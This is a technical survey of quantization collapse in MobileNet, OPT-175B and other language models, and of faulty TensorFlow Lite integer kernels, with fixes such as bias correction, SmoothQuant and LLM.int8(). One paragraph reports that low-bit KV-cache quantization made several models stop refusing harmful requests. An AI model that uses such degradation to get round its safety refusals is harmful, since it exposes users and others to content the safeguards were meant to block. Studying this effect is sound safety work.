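*A Quantization-Friendly Separable Convolution for MobileNets* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case in the first depthwise layer of MobileNet v1. Six of its 32 channels produced zeros for every image, which can happen when an earlier ReLU outputs only zeros. Because their variance was zero and ε was 0.001, their multiplier was γ/√0.001, or about 32γ, compared with about γ for a channel with a variance of 1. The six channels contributed nothing to the network's answers, but their inflated weights set the scale for the other 26.

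This copy of MobileNet v1 scored 70.50% in floating point and 1.80% in 8 bits. Sheng and colleagues then replaced the variance of the six dead channels, and of others like them, with the average variance of the remaining channels in their layer. This raised the 8-bit score to 45.73% without retraining. Dead channels therefore caused well over half of the loss, but the 8-bit score was still about 25 points below the floating-point score.

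Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of folding by quantizing only the weights of a different trained copy of MobileNet v1, which scored 71.88% in floating point. With one scale per layer, it scored 69.58% without folding and 66.88% with it. With one scale per channel, it scored 71.59% either way. Folding cannot reduce accuracy here because multiplying a channel's weights by 32 also multiplies its scale by 32, which leaves the integers unchanged.

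Wu and colleagues' copies of MobileNet did not collapse. Their MobileNet v2 still scored 70.21% with folding and one scale per layer. Yun and Wong trained four variants of MobileNet v1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels, and in 8 bits the variants' accuracy fell from about 79% to between 66% and 72%. So the collapse depends on the weights from a particular training run as well as on the network's design.

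### Small channels round to zero

*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one channel has weights from −128 to 128 and another in the same layer has weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest weight sets the scale at 128/127, or 1.008, so any weight between −0.504 and 0.504 rounds to 0. All nine weights of the second channel become 0, and the channel outputs only its bias for every photograph.

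Nagel and colleagues found strong differences between channel ranges in the first depthwise layer of MobileNet v2 and in several others.

Adding bits is an inefficient fix. A channel with a range 256 times smaller than its layer's needs 16 bits to reach the precision that the largest channel has at 8 bits. In Nagel and colleagues' tests, the unmodified MobileNet v2 still lost a lot of accuracy at 12 bits.

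In a depthwise layer, only one filter reads each input channel, so if that filter is damaged, the channel's information does not get past the layer. MobileNet v2 is partly protected because it has residual connections, which MobileNet v1 lacks. These add the input of certain blocks to their output and so carry information past a damaged layer.

Standard convolutions have a milder form of the same problem. Yun and Wong compared MobileNet v1 with VGG-19, an older network built from standard convolutions. VGG-19's weight ranges were about ten times smaller than MobileNet v1's, and its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 64.9%, while MobileNet v1's fell from 71.04% to 3.00%. The trained VGG-19 had no batch normalization, so this comparison does not separate the effect of depthwise filters from the effect of folding batch normalization into the weights.

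### A rounding error that does not average out

Unequal ranges also make a different kind of error worse. Once a converter has rounded the weights, their errors stay the same for every input. If δ₁ to δ_k are the errors in a channel's *k* weights and x₁ to x_k are the incoming activations, the output is off by

δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δ_k x_k

If the activations all have the same average E[x], the average error over many photographs is E[x] × (δ₁ + … + δ_k), which is zero only if the rounding errors add up to zero. Otherwise the channel's output shifts in the same direction, by a similar amount, for photographs of every kind.

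With a step of 0.1 and nine weights, the errors typically add up to 0.1 × √(9/12), or about 0.09. If the average activation is 2, the channel shifts by about 0.17. In a filter with *k* weights, the total error grows with √k and the output grows roughly in proportion to *k*, so the shift relative to the output shrinks as 1/√k. *Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (Finkelstein, Almog and Grobman, 2019) gives this estimate. By its formula, a nine-weight filter has a relative shift almost six times that of a 288-weight filter.

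In MobileNet v1, the measured shift, given as relative average error, was 0.029 for a channel of the first layer, which has 27 weights per filter, and 0.239 for a channel of the first depthwise layer. The next pointwise layer combines these shifts with others and passes the result on. Depthwise filters cannot be the only source of the shifts, because Finkelstein and colleagues also found large ones in Inception-v1, which has no depthwise layers.

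A constant shift is easy to correct by subtracting it from the channel's bias, which the integer network already stores with high precision. To estimate the shifts, Finkelstein and colleagues ran as few as eight unlabelled images through the original and converted networks. They compared each channel's average output in the two networks and corrected one layer at a time, because each correction changes the inputs of the next layer.

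Finkelstein and colleagues removed the dead channels from the MobileNets before converting them. With one scale per layer, MobileNet v1 then lost 7.9 points and v2 lost 16.4, and correcting the biases cut these losses to 0.9 and 1.4. The loss that remained after removing the dead channels therefore came mostly from constant shifts. However, the correction can also reduce accuracy. ResNet-50 lost only 0.27 points to plain conversion but more than 10 after the correction, and they could not find out why. A second method, which trains only the biases on 1,000 unlabelled images to match the original network's outputs, left ResNet-50 with a loss of 0.30 points.

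### Repairing the network without retraining

Nagel and colleagues treated unequal ranges and constant shifts separately in a copy of MobileNet v2 that scored 71.72% in floating point. They used one scale per layer throughout.

| Change before conversion | Accuracy in 8 bits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| Bias correction alone | 52.02% |
| Equalized ranges | 69.91% |
| Equalized ranges, large biases moved to the next layer | 70.92% |
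| All of these, with bias correction | 71.19% |
| For comparison: one scale per channel, no other change | 70.65% |

Equalization relies on a property of the ReLU. For any positive number *s*, ReLU(s × x) = s × ReLU(x). An engineer can therefore divide all the weights of channel *i* in one layer by a number s_i, along with its bias, and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by s_i. The two changes cancel, and the floating-point network computes what it did before. If r₁ is the range of the channel's weights in the first layer and r₂ the range of the weights that read it in the next, the best choice is

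s_i = (1/r₂) × √(r₁ × r₂) = √(r₁/r₂)

Both ranges then become √(r₁ × r₂).

Suppose channel A has ranges of 256 and 1 in the two layers, and channel B has ranges of 1 and 4. For channel A, *s* is 16 and both ranges become 16. For channel B, *s* is 0.5 and both become 2. The first layer's step falls from 1.008 to 0.063. Channel B's weights in that layer all rounded to 0 before. They now extend up to 16 steps on either side of 0.

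The procedure reduces precision in the second layer, where channel B's weights now also reach only 16 steps, down from 127. This does far less harm than losing the channel, and repeating the procedure over successive pairs of layers spreads the remaining error.

MobileNet v2 needed two adjustments for the rescaling to work. It uses ReLU6, which also caps values at 6, and rescaling would require a different cap for each channel. Nagel and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary ReLU, which lowered floating-point accuracy by 0.02 points. Dividing by an *s* below 1 also enlarges a channel's bias, which can widen the activation range of the whole layer. They moved part of each large bias into the next layer, where the weights and bias can absorb it. This raised 8-bit accuracy by one point.

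Bias correction subtracts the average error from the bias:

corrected bias = bias − (rounded weights − original weights) × E[x]

For a depthwise channel, the second term is the sum of the nine rounding errors multiplied by the average activation. Nagel and colleagues could calculate E[x] without any images. Batch normalization gives the previous layer's outputs a known mean β and spread γ, and if they follow a bell curve, their average after a ReLU is

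E[x] = γ × φ(β/γ) + β × Φ(β/γ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the share of it below a given point. With β = 0 and γ = 1, this gives 0.40. Measuring the averages on sample images instead gave almost the same final accuracy, 71.15% against 71.19%.

Bias correction raises accuracy to 52.02% (second row) by adding a constant to each channel, without changing any weight or weight scale. The rounded weights must therefore have kept enough information to label half the photographs correctly, even though the uncorrected network labelled almost none of them correctly. Uncorrected shifts can destroy that information before it reaches the output. For example, if a shift makes a channel negative for every photograph, the ReLU turns it into a constant zero.

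In another test that supports the same conclusion, Nagel and colleagues clipped all the folded weights to between −15 and 15, which makes the ranges more equal but introduces a strong one-sided error. The 8-bit network's accuracy was only 2.55%, but bias correction raised it to 70.43%, almost as high as with careful equalization.

The repairs also worked on other tasks. An object detector built on MobileNet v2 fell from 68.5 to 10.6 on the usual precision score for detection, and the full method brought it back to 67.9.

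Retraining can also prevent the collapse. With quantization-aware training and still only one scale per layer, Krishnamoorthi's MobileNets reached 70.0% and 70.9%. Sheng and colleagues removed the batch normalization and ReLU6 from MobileNet v1's depthwise layers, then retrained it in floating point. The new version scored 70.77% in floating point and 68.03% in 8 bits. Converters now usually give each channel its own weight scale, but this does not solve the problem for every small network. The later MobileNetV3 loses between 2.6 and 55.4 points under the recipes tested in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*.

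### How errors narrow the set of labels

A classifier with three labels shows why these errors can make a network give different photographs the same label. Each logit is a part that depends on the photograph plus a constant bias from the final layer. Suppose the biases are 0.1 for "cat", −0.2 for "dog" and 0.3 for "ship". The table gives the logits in that order, with the resulting label in brackets.

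| Version of the network | Photo of a cat | Photo of a dog | Photo of a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 (cat) | 0.8, 2.9, 0.6 (dog) | 0.5, 0.4, 2.6 (ship) |
| Small independent errors | 2.8, 1.3, 0.6 (cat) | 1.1, 2.7, 0.5 (dog) | 0.4, 0.6, 2.3 (ship) |
| "Dog" shifted up by 3 for every photo | 3.0, 4.0, 0.5 (dog) | 0.8, 5.9, 0.6 (dog) | 0.5, 3.4, 2.6 (dog) |
| Photo-dependent part reduced to a tenth | 0.39, −0.08, 0.32 (cat) | 0.17, 0.11, 0.33 (ship) | 0.14, −0.14, 0.53 (ship) |
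| Photo-dependent part lost | 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 (ship) | 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 (ship) | 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 (ship) |

Independent errors of up to 0.3 don't change any label here, because every margin is at least 2. Adding 3 to the "dog" logit for every photograph makes "dog" the top prediction each time. The logits still differ from photo to photo, and subtracting 3 from the "dog" logit would restore all three labels, much as bias correction does.

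As the photo-dependent part shrinks, the constants have more influence on the answer. Once that part is a tenth of its original size, the model no longer answers "dog", because that label has the lowest bias. When nothing of the photo-dependent part is left, the model always picks the label with the highest bias, and correcting the constants cannot restore the lost labels.

*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018), a paper about ReLU networks that fail during training, proves that a network becomes a constant function once one of its layers outputs zero for every input. Only the weights and biases of the later layers determine that constant. The same reasoning applies if a layer outputs any fixed set of values, such as its biases when all its weights round to zero, provided no residual connection bypasses the layer.

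In a real network the shifts begin many layers before the logits and may vary between photographs. Several of the 1,000 labels may also end up with similar advantages. A damaged network could then predict a few different labels, depending on which differences between photographs remain.

### What a score of 0.1% leaves open

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each label. A network that always gives the same label is right on exactly 50 of them, and one that guesses at random is right on about 50, give or take 7, so Krishnamoorthi's rounded accuracy of 0.1% is consistent with both.

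Some scores do rule out a completely constant answer. Each label can supply at most 50 right answers, so a network needs at least two labels to score more than 0.1%, and at least 18 to score 1.8%. Applying this rule to the published results gives a minimum for each:

| Result | Accuracy in 8 bits | Fewest labels the network can have used |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 and v2 (Krishnamoorthi) | 0.1% | 1 |
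| MobileNet v2 (Nagel and colleagues) | 0.12% | 2 |
| MobileNet v2, wider (Krishnamoorthi) | 0.4% | 4 |
| MobileNet v1 (Sheng and colleagues) | 1.80% | 18 |
| MobileNet v1 (Yun and Wong) | 3.00% | 30 |

*Low Power Inference for On-Device Visual Recognition with a Quantization-Friendly Solution* (2019) reports 1.23% for a MobileNet v2, so the network must have predicted at least 13 different labels. These counts are only lower limits. A network that scores 0.12% could have predicted two labels or all thousand, since random guessing could easily get 60 answers right.

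Krishnamoorthi, Nagel and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues, and Yun and Wong all report accuracy without counting the labels that the damaged network gave. Yun and Wong also measured the cross-entropy between the original network's label probabilities and the converted network's, which rises as the converted network gives less probability to the labels that the original favoured. The converted MobileNet v1 averaged 7.46, which is higher than the 6.91 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) that a network would average by giving all 1,000 labels the same probability.

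The converted network therefore made confident predictions that were usually wrong. Constant shifts that favour a few labels would produce this result, but so would confident errors spread across all the labels. Counting how often the network predicted each label over the 50,000 photographs would distinguish the two. It would not identify the cause, because faulty integer operations have also made MobileNet v2 and v3 give constant output.

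## OPT-175B: a few very large activations destroy 8-bit inference

Unequal weight ranges caused most of the damage in MobileNet, but in the large language models of 2022, activations stretched the scale. One of these models, Meta's OPT-175B, has 175 billion weights. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2023) converted its weights and activations directly to 8 bits, with one scale for each layer's whole activation array. The table compares the result with FP16, in percent.

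| Test | Task | FP16 | Direct 8-bit | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 74.7 | 0.0 | about 0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose one of four continuations | 59.3 | 25.6 | 25 |
| PIQA | Choose one of two solutions to a practical problem | 79.7 | 53.4 | 50 |
| WinoGrande | Choose one of two words for a gap | 72.6 | 50.3 | 50 |
| OpenBookQA | Choose one of four answers to a science question | 34.0 | 14.0 | 25 |
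| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 59.9 | about 49 | 50 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier of two causes or effects | 88.0 | 56.0 | 50 |
| Average | | 66.9 | 35.5 | 35.7 |

The converted model's average of 35.5% is almost what guessing would score on these seven tests. Random choice on OpenBookQA's 500 questions would score 25%, give or take 2 points. The model scored 14%, so it must have leaned towards wrong options.

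The same damage appears in perplexity, a measure that does not use answer options. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 11 is equivalent to choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, OPT-175B's perplexity rose from 10.99 to 93,080. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have done better. Like the converted MobileNet v1, OPT-175B gave high probability to wrong predictions.

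### A few channels set the scale

The activations entering a transformer layer form a table with one row per token and one column per channel. Xiao and colleagues found that, for every token, the same few channels held values about 100 times larger than the rest.

If the largest value in the array is m, the scale is m/127. A channel whose own largest value is m_i can then use only about

256 × m_i / m

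of the 256 levels. For a channel 100 times smaller than the largest, that is 2.56, so 2 or 3 levels.

In one layer of OPT-13B, a smaller model of the same family, activations in some channels exceeded 70. If the other channels stay between −0.7 and 0.7, a maximum of 70 gives a step of 70/127, or 0.55. Every value in those other channels then becomes −0.55, 0 or 0.55, and anything smaller than 0.28 in magnitude becomes 0. This is the same problem as in the earlier example with a single weight of 50, but it occurs for every token.

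Giving each activation channel its own scale helps, but giving each token its own scale does not, because the same channels are large in every token. Averaged over LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, OPT-66B scored 69.5% in FP16, 33.1% with one scale per array, 32.9% with one per token and 69.4% with one per channel. The per-channel result came from a simulation, because fast integer kernels cannot use a separate scale for each activation channel.

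Clipping the large values does not work either, because the model depends on them. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted any activation of magnitude 6 or more as an outlier, and looked for channels where outliers appeared in at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of the token positions. A model with 6.7 billion weights produced about 150,000 outliers for a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels. Setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random channels raised it by 0.1%.

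The loss of these channels also reduced the largest attention weight, which measures how strongly the model concentrates on one earlier token, from about 40% to about 20% on average. An 8-bit scale therefore has to cover the outliers and still represent values a hundred times smaller, and 256 evenly spaced levels are too few to do both.

### Keeping the outliers in 16 bits

Dettmers and colleagues' remedy, also called LLM.int8(), splits each matrix multiplication in two. For each layer, the software finds the channels that contain at least one value above 6. It multiplies those channels by their weights in FP16, multiplies all the others in INT8, and adds the two results:

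output = (outlier channels × their weights, in FP16) + (other channels × their weights, in INT8)

Removing the outliers lets the remaining values use a much finer scale. Models of up to 13 billion weights had at most seven outlier channels, so more than 99.9% of the values stayed in 8 bits. The method also gives each token and each column of weights its own scale.

The table shows perplexity on web text for models of five sizes, where lower is better.

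| Method | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| INT8, one scale per array | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| INT8, one scale per token and weight column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier channels in FP16 | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

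With plain INT8, the 13-billion-weight model predicted text worse than the model half its size. The smallest model also lost a lot of accuracy, and the split restored it in both models.

On OPT-175B, Xiao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 66.7% and a perplexity of 11.10 with LLM.int8(), both almost the same as in FP16. The method nearly halves memory use, but the part it computes in FP16 slows it down. In their test on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, OPT-13B took 153 milliseconds to process four 256-token texts in FP16 and 237 milliseconds with LLM.int8().

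### Moving the range into the weights

SmoothQuant keeps all the large multiplications in INT8. It divides each activation channel *j* by a number s_j and multiplies the weights that read the channel by the same number, so the floating-point result does not change. This resembles the equalization that repaired MobileNet v2, except that it balances activations against weights instead of one layer's weights against the next. The number is

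s_j = (max |X_j|)^α / (max |W_j|)^(1−α)

where X_j are the channel's activations, W_j are the weights that read it, and α controls how much of the range moves into the weights. With α = 0.5, s_j is √(max |X_j| / max |W_j|), and the largest activation and the largest weight both become √(max |X_j| × max |W_j|).

Suppose again that an outlier channel reaches 70, an ordinary channel reaches 0.7, and the weights that multiply each channel reach 0.7. For the outlier channel, *s* is 10, so its activations and weights now both reach 7. For the ordinary channel, *s* is 1 and nothing changes. The outlier channel's maximum is now 10 times the ordinary channel's instead of 100 times, so the ordinary activations get about 25 levels instead of 2 or 3.

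This makes the weights less precise. If the whole weight array has one scale, the weights that multiply the ordinary channel also drop to about 25 levels. Weights usually tolerate this, since many language models lose little accuracy with 4-bit weights, but there is a limit. On LAMBADA, OPT-175B kept its accuracy only with α between 0.4 and 0.6. Below that range the activations were too hard to represent, and above it the weights were. Models with different outliers need different values. Xiao and colleagues used 0.75 for GLM-130B, where about 30% of the activations were outliers, and 0.85 to 0.9 for Llama 2.

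An engineer measures the activation ranges once, on 512 sample sentences in these experiments, and usually merges the division into the preceding layer so that it adds no computation at run time. In the fastest setting, which uses one fixed scale for each weight array and each activation array, OPT-175B averaged 66.8% accuracy with a perplexity of 11.17. OPT-13B took 112 milliseconds on the speed test above, faster than in FP16. The method also preserved the 73.1% average accuracy of MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion weights, and let it run on 8 graphics chips instead of 16.

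SmoothQuant is now part of TorchAO, PyTorch's quantization library. *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (Xia, Cui and Cao, 2026) describes the integration. On small language models of the BERT family, used for tasks such as sorting and ranking text, SmoothQuant raised throughput up to 5.8 times with negligible loss of accuracy.

### Which other models fail at 8 bits

Xiao and colleagues applied the same direct conversion to two other models of similar size. BLOOM-176B's average accuracy on four tests fell only from 68.2% to 64.2%. GLM-130B's fell from 73.8% to 26.9% on a different set of four, where guessing would average about 27%. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model fails this way.

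Dettmers and colleagues had found that the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, and that quantization began to fail at about the same size. When they plotted outliers against perplexity instead of size, the share changed smoothly. They concluded that size was only one factor, along with others such as the amount and quality of training data.

Later models support that view. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, converted the weights and activations of six models to 8 bits without any remedy for outliers. Only OPT-6.7B got clearly worse. Llama 1, 2 and 3 and Mistral (7 or 8 billion weights each) and Command-R (35 billion) barely changed. They see outliers as a by-product of training choices, not an inevitable result of scale, and point out that much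 of the quantization literature rests on experiments with OPT.

Their test used one activation scale per token, though, which is less damaging than one scale for the whole array. It cannot show that newer models would stay accurate under the conversion that made OPT-175B's accuracy collapse.

### Outliers in current models

Some newer models still produce very large activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 24 open models and recorded the largest activation in each. The peaks differed by nearly four orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-7B reached 13,248 and Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1,000. Gemma 3 27B reached 696,320, more than ten times the largest number that FP16 can hold.

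In 20 of the 24 models, at least one activation exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median for its token. Within a family, larger models usually had larger peaks, but the differences between families were much greater. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable ordinary models, though this result comes from only two pairs.

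Chen and colleagues also converted the activations of one layer in each of eight models to 8 bits, with a single scale per array. The signal-to-error ratio was highest in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 29.1 decibels. Most models with medium or high peaks reached 10 to 14 decibels, or errors of 20% to 30% of the signal. Choosing a scale that clipped the top 0.1% of values lowered the ratio to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels, so the error was almost as large as the signal. This is further evidence against clipping as a remedy. However, the test did not measure the effect on the models' answers, and it used the layer with the highest peak. Most transformers also rescale these values in a normalization step before the next multiplication, so the peaks overstate the range that an integer kernel must handle.

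Newer models can have such peaks and still work after 8-bit conversion, probably because their outliers are of a different kind. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) distinguishes systematic outliers, which fill a few channels for every token, from massive outliers, which exceed 1,000 but occur at only a few tokens. With one scale per token, a massive outlier spoils the precision of only its own token. OPT's outliers were systematic, so they spoiled the precision of almost every token.

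Some current models also have systematic outliers. *OCGQuant* (2026) found that the same few channels had large activations from token to token in two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. The most extreme values were in Qwen3. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) found outliers in diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of one after another. Their massive outliers affected more tokens than those of ordinary language models.

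Some models therefore need more bits for activations than others. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested lower precision in the attention cache, where a language model stores activations for earlier tokens. The models' refusals of harmful requests broke down at 6 bits in a Qwen model, at 4 bits in Mistral-7B, and only at 2 bits in Llama and Gemma. At 6 bits, the Qwen model's score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%.

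### A 4-bit penalty that grows late in training

A model can also become fragile because of its weights, without any large outliers. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) studied 154 published copies of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million weights, saved at different points in training. Armstrong rounded each copy's weights to 4 bits, with one scale per group of 128 weights, and separately to 8 bits, with one scale per output channel, leaving the activations in floating point. The penalty is the percentage increase in perplexity from rounding.

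| Training step | FP32 perplexity | 4-bit penalty | 8-bit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 42.8 | 5.9% | 0.06% |
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

The FP32 model stopped improving at step 77,000, and the 4-bit penalty then grew about fortyfold. The final 4-bit copy has a perplexity of about 218, worse than the FP32 model's 110 after only 1,000 steps. A developer who tracked only the FP32 perplexity would have seen almost no sign of this degradation.

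Growing outliers among the weights cannot be the cause of the penalty. Armstrong measured the weights' kurtosis, which rises when a distribution has more extreme values. It peaked at step 87,000 and then fell from 27.9 to 3.3 while the penalty grew sharply. Armstrong suggests that continued training moved many weights to positions that a grid of 16 levels represents badly and a grid of 256 represents well, but does not show which positions these are or why training favours them.

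Armstrong only partly reproduced the growth by resuming training from step 70,000 with the original schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. By step 100,000 the 4-bit penalty was 12.3%, compared with 47.0% in the original run. Armstrong attributes the slower growth to using about 8,000 tokens per step instead of two million. Raising the learning rate back to its maximum every 10,000 steps led to a larger penalty of 16.7%.

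These results come from one small model and one body of training text. But Armstrong cites a study by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, with models of up to 32 billion weights, in which validation loss and quantization error also diverged once the learning rate began to fall.

### The drop between 3 and 2 bits

Most language models work with 4-bit weights but fail somewhere below that, and the size of the rounding error suggests why. In a group of 128 weights that follow a bell curve, the largest and smallest typically lie about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean. Four bits divide that range into 15 steps, 3 bits into 7 and 2 bits into 3. Rounding error has a variance of s²/12, where s is the step size, so the typical error is 10%, 21% and 50% of the weights' standard deviation, respectively.

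Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, in percent.

| Test | FP16 | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four-option exam questions | 63.42 | 61.44 | 49.11 | 24.18 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 56.79 | 51.33 | 10.16 | 0.99 |

At 3 bits, the model still answers about half the exam questions correctly, but its mathematics score is close to zero. A worked solution needs many correct steps in a row, rather than the one choice needed for an exam question.

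Zhou and colleagues argue that 2-bit models fail differently from 4-bit ones. When a 4-bit model gets a fact wrong, the right answer usually remains among its top few candidates, but at 2 bits it drops to a rank in the thousands. The 4-bit errors looked much like random noise, while the 2-bit errors lay mostly along the same directions as the model's signal, so at 2 bits we can no longer assume that errors are unrelated to the values.

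The damage also starts in the early layers. On facts that the FP16 and 4-bit models both recalled correctly, rounding the first two of 32 layers to 2 bits, with the other 30 left in FP16, cut accuracy from 100% to 41.65%. Rounding the first six cut it to 2.51%. Keeping the first two layers of the 4-bit model in 8 bits recovered 67.91% of the facts it had lost. Keeping early layers in higher precision did not restore the 2-bit model's accuracy.

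Other 2026 studies found the drop at about the same point. Prejzner (2026) gave three Polish language models 67 tasks that mostly required them to look up weather data with software tools, and reported the results in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*. Between the 3-bit and 2-bit versions, the share of tasks solved fell from 71.6% to 4.5% for an 11-billion-weight model, from 46.3% to 14.9% for a 7-billion-weight model derived from it, and from 22.4% to 1.5% for an unrelated 8-billion-weight model.

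In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models converted to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. At the lowest setting, Q2_K, which uses about 2.6 bits per weight, some of the published files were unusable. Most models above about 3 billion weights held up on the vocabulary test, while models below 2 billion lost 20% to 67% of their definitions of rare words. At a common 4-bit setting, no model with at least a billion weights showed clear damage.

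Perplexity did not reliably predict the milder losses. Two Q2_K files had almost the same perplexity penalty, 44.7% and 47.6%, but one lost 3.6% of its definitions and the other 43.6%. Files of the same model from different publishers also behaved differently, so test results for one file may not apply to another.

Model size and task also matter. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stayed stable with 2-bit weights on a science test and on GSM8K, but a smaller model could become unstable on the same task.

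The outcome also depends on more than the number of bits. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compared ordinary 2-bit rounding, which treats each weight separately, with vector codebooks, which replace a group of weights with the closest entry in a table of typical groups. Ordinary rounding collapsed, but the codebooks kept strong question-answering scores and, with well-chosen data for calibration and repair, much of the ability to write text.

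### What a collapsed language model answers

Xiao and colleagues published scores for the broken OPT-175B but not its answers. The model's scores on the two-option tests are equally consistent with random guessing and with a fixed preference for one option, as is the 24.18% that Llama-3.1-8B scored on MMLU at 2 bits.

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) tested Cloe, a model whose weights take only three values, on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and counted its answers. Cloe scored 22.97%.

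| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloe | 13,852 | 113 | 14 | 63 |
| Cloe after further training on example answers | 6,801 | 2,505 | 1,248 | 3,488 |
| The BF16 model that served as its teacher | 301 | 2,914 | 2,524 | 8,303 |

Cloe answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions, which is prediction collapse as defined earlier. Cloe learned from a teacher model, so its training as well as its low precision may have contributed to this. The teacher's answers were also lopsided, with "D" chosen 59% of the time, so a lopsided count means little unless it is compared with the original model's count. The researchers then stopped asking for a letter and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer.

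Models that generate free text collapse in more varied ways. Zhou and colleagues' 2-bit models tended to complete factual sentences with very common tokens such as "the" or a full stop. On mathematics problems, 2-bit Llama-3.1-8B produced meaningless numbers and repeated itself, and its median answer grew from 77 tokens to 151. Milder damage can be harder to notice. In the vocabulary test by Singh and colleagues, the Q2_K version of Granite-4.0-H-1B could no longer define "dirge", a mournful song, but still used the word in fluent sentences, such as one about taking a dirge through Europe.

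The failures of Prejzner's 11-billion-weight model were harder to recognize. At 2 bits, 37 of its 64 failures were well-formed answers given at the first step, without looking anything up. Of these, 36 stated a temperature or forecast that no tool had returned, or an alert that no tool had sent. Eighteen of the 37 followed the pattern of an example sentence in the model's instructions, which gives the weather in Kraków as 7.5 °C and raining, and 15 of those kept the 7.5 °C.

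## TensorFlow Lite: faulty integer operations that give constant output

MobileNet and OPT-175B collapsed because their 8-bit scales were too coarse for the numbers they had to represent. Even with suitable scales, a network can collapse if the code for its integer arithmetic is wrong. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) reported two such faults in Google's TensorFlow Lite.

When quantized image classifiers were run on Pixel phones and scored on ImageNet, some MobileNets scored 0%, with invalid or constant output, and the app reported no error. (Chance level is 0.1%, which rounds to 0%.) App developers were having similar trouble, and a large social media company had found that some of its quantized networks did not work on particular chips. Engineers usually looked for the cause by saving the output of each suspect operation and comparing it with the output of a second program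 they had written themselves, which could take weeks or months.

### One file, two sets of kernels

TensorFlow Lite includes two sets of kernels. The optimized kernels use processor-specific instructions and arrange their work to avoid slow memory access. The reference kernels do the same calculations in plain loops that are easy to read and check. A developer can switch between the sets without changing the model file, so the weights, scales and zero points stay the same.

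Qiu and colleagues first ran the FP32 versions on the phone and lost only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, so the app was feeding the networks correct images and the conversion to the phone's file format had not broken them. They then ran each INT8 file under both sets of kernels.

| Kernels running the INT8 file | MobileNet v2 | MobileNet v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Worked, with 1 to 3 points lost | Failed |
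| Optimized | Failed | Failed |

MobileNet v2 worked with the reference kernels, so its integer file was correct and the fault had to be in the optimized kernels. MobileNet v3 failed with both sets of kernels, so switching between them could not show where its fault was.

The reference kernels are too slow to serve as a workaround. On a Pixel 4, the INT8 MobileNet v2 took 21.7 seconds per image with them and 98 milliseconds with the optimized ones.

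### Finding the faulty layer

To find where each network went wrong, Qiu and colleagues saved the output of every layer on the phone, ran the same images through the original network, and compared the two. For each layer they computed

normalized error = √(average of (eᵢ − rᵢ)²) / (largest eᵢ − smallest eᵢ)

where the eᵢ are the layer's outputs on the phone and the rᵢ are the original network's. The numerator is the root mean square error. Dividing by the layer's output range makes layers comparable. If a layer's outputs run from −2 to 4, a typical error of 0.06 is 1% of the range and a typical error of 1.8 is 30%.

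Rounding a layer's output to 8 bits adds an error of about 0.1% of the output's range, because the typical error is 0.29 of a step and the range has 255 steps. Rounded weights and errors from earlier layers add to this error. With the reference kernels, the normalized error of MobileNet v2 stayed below 10% in every layer, which fits its small loss of accuracy.

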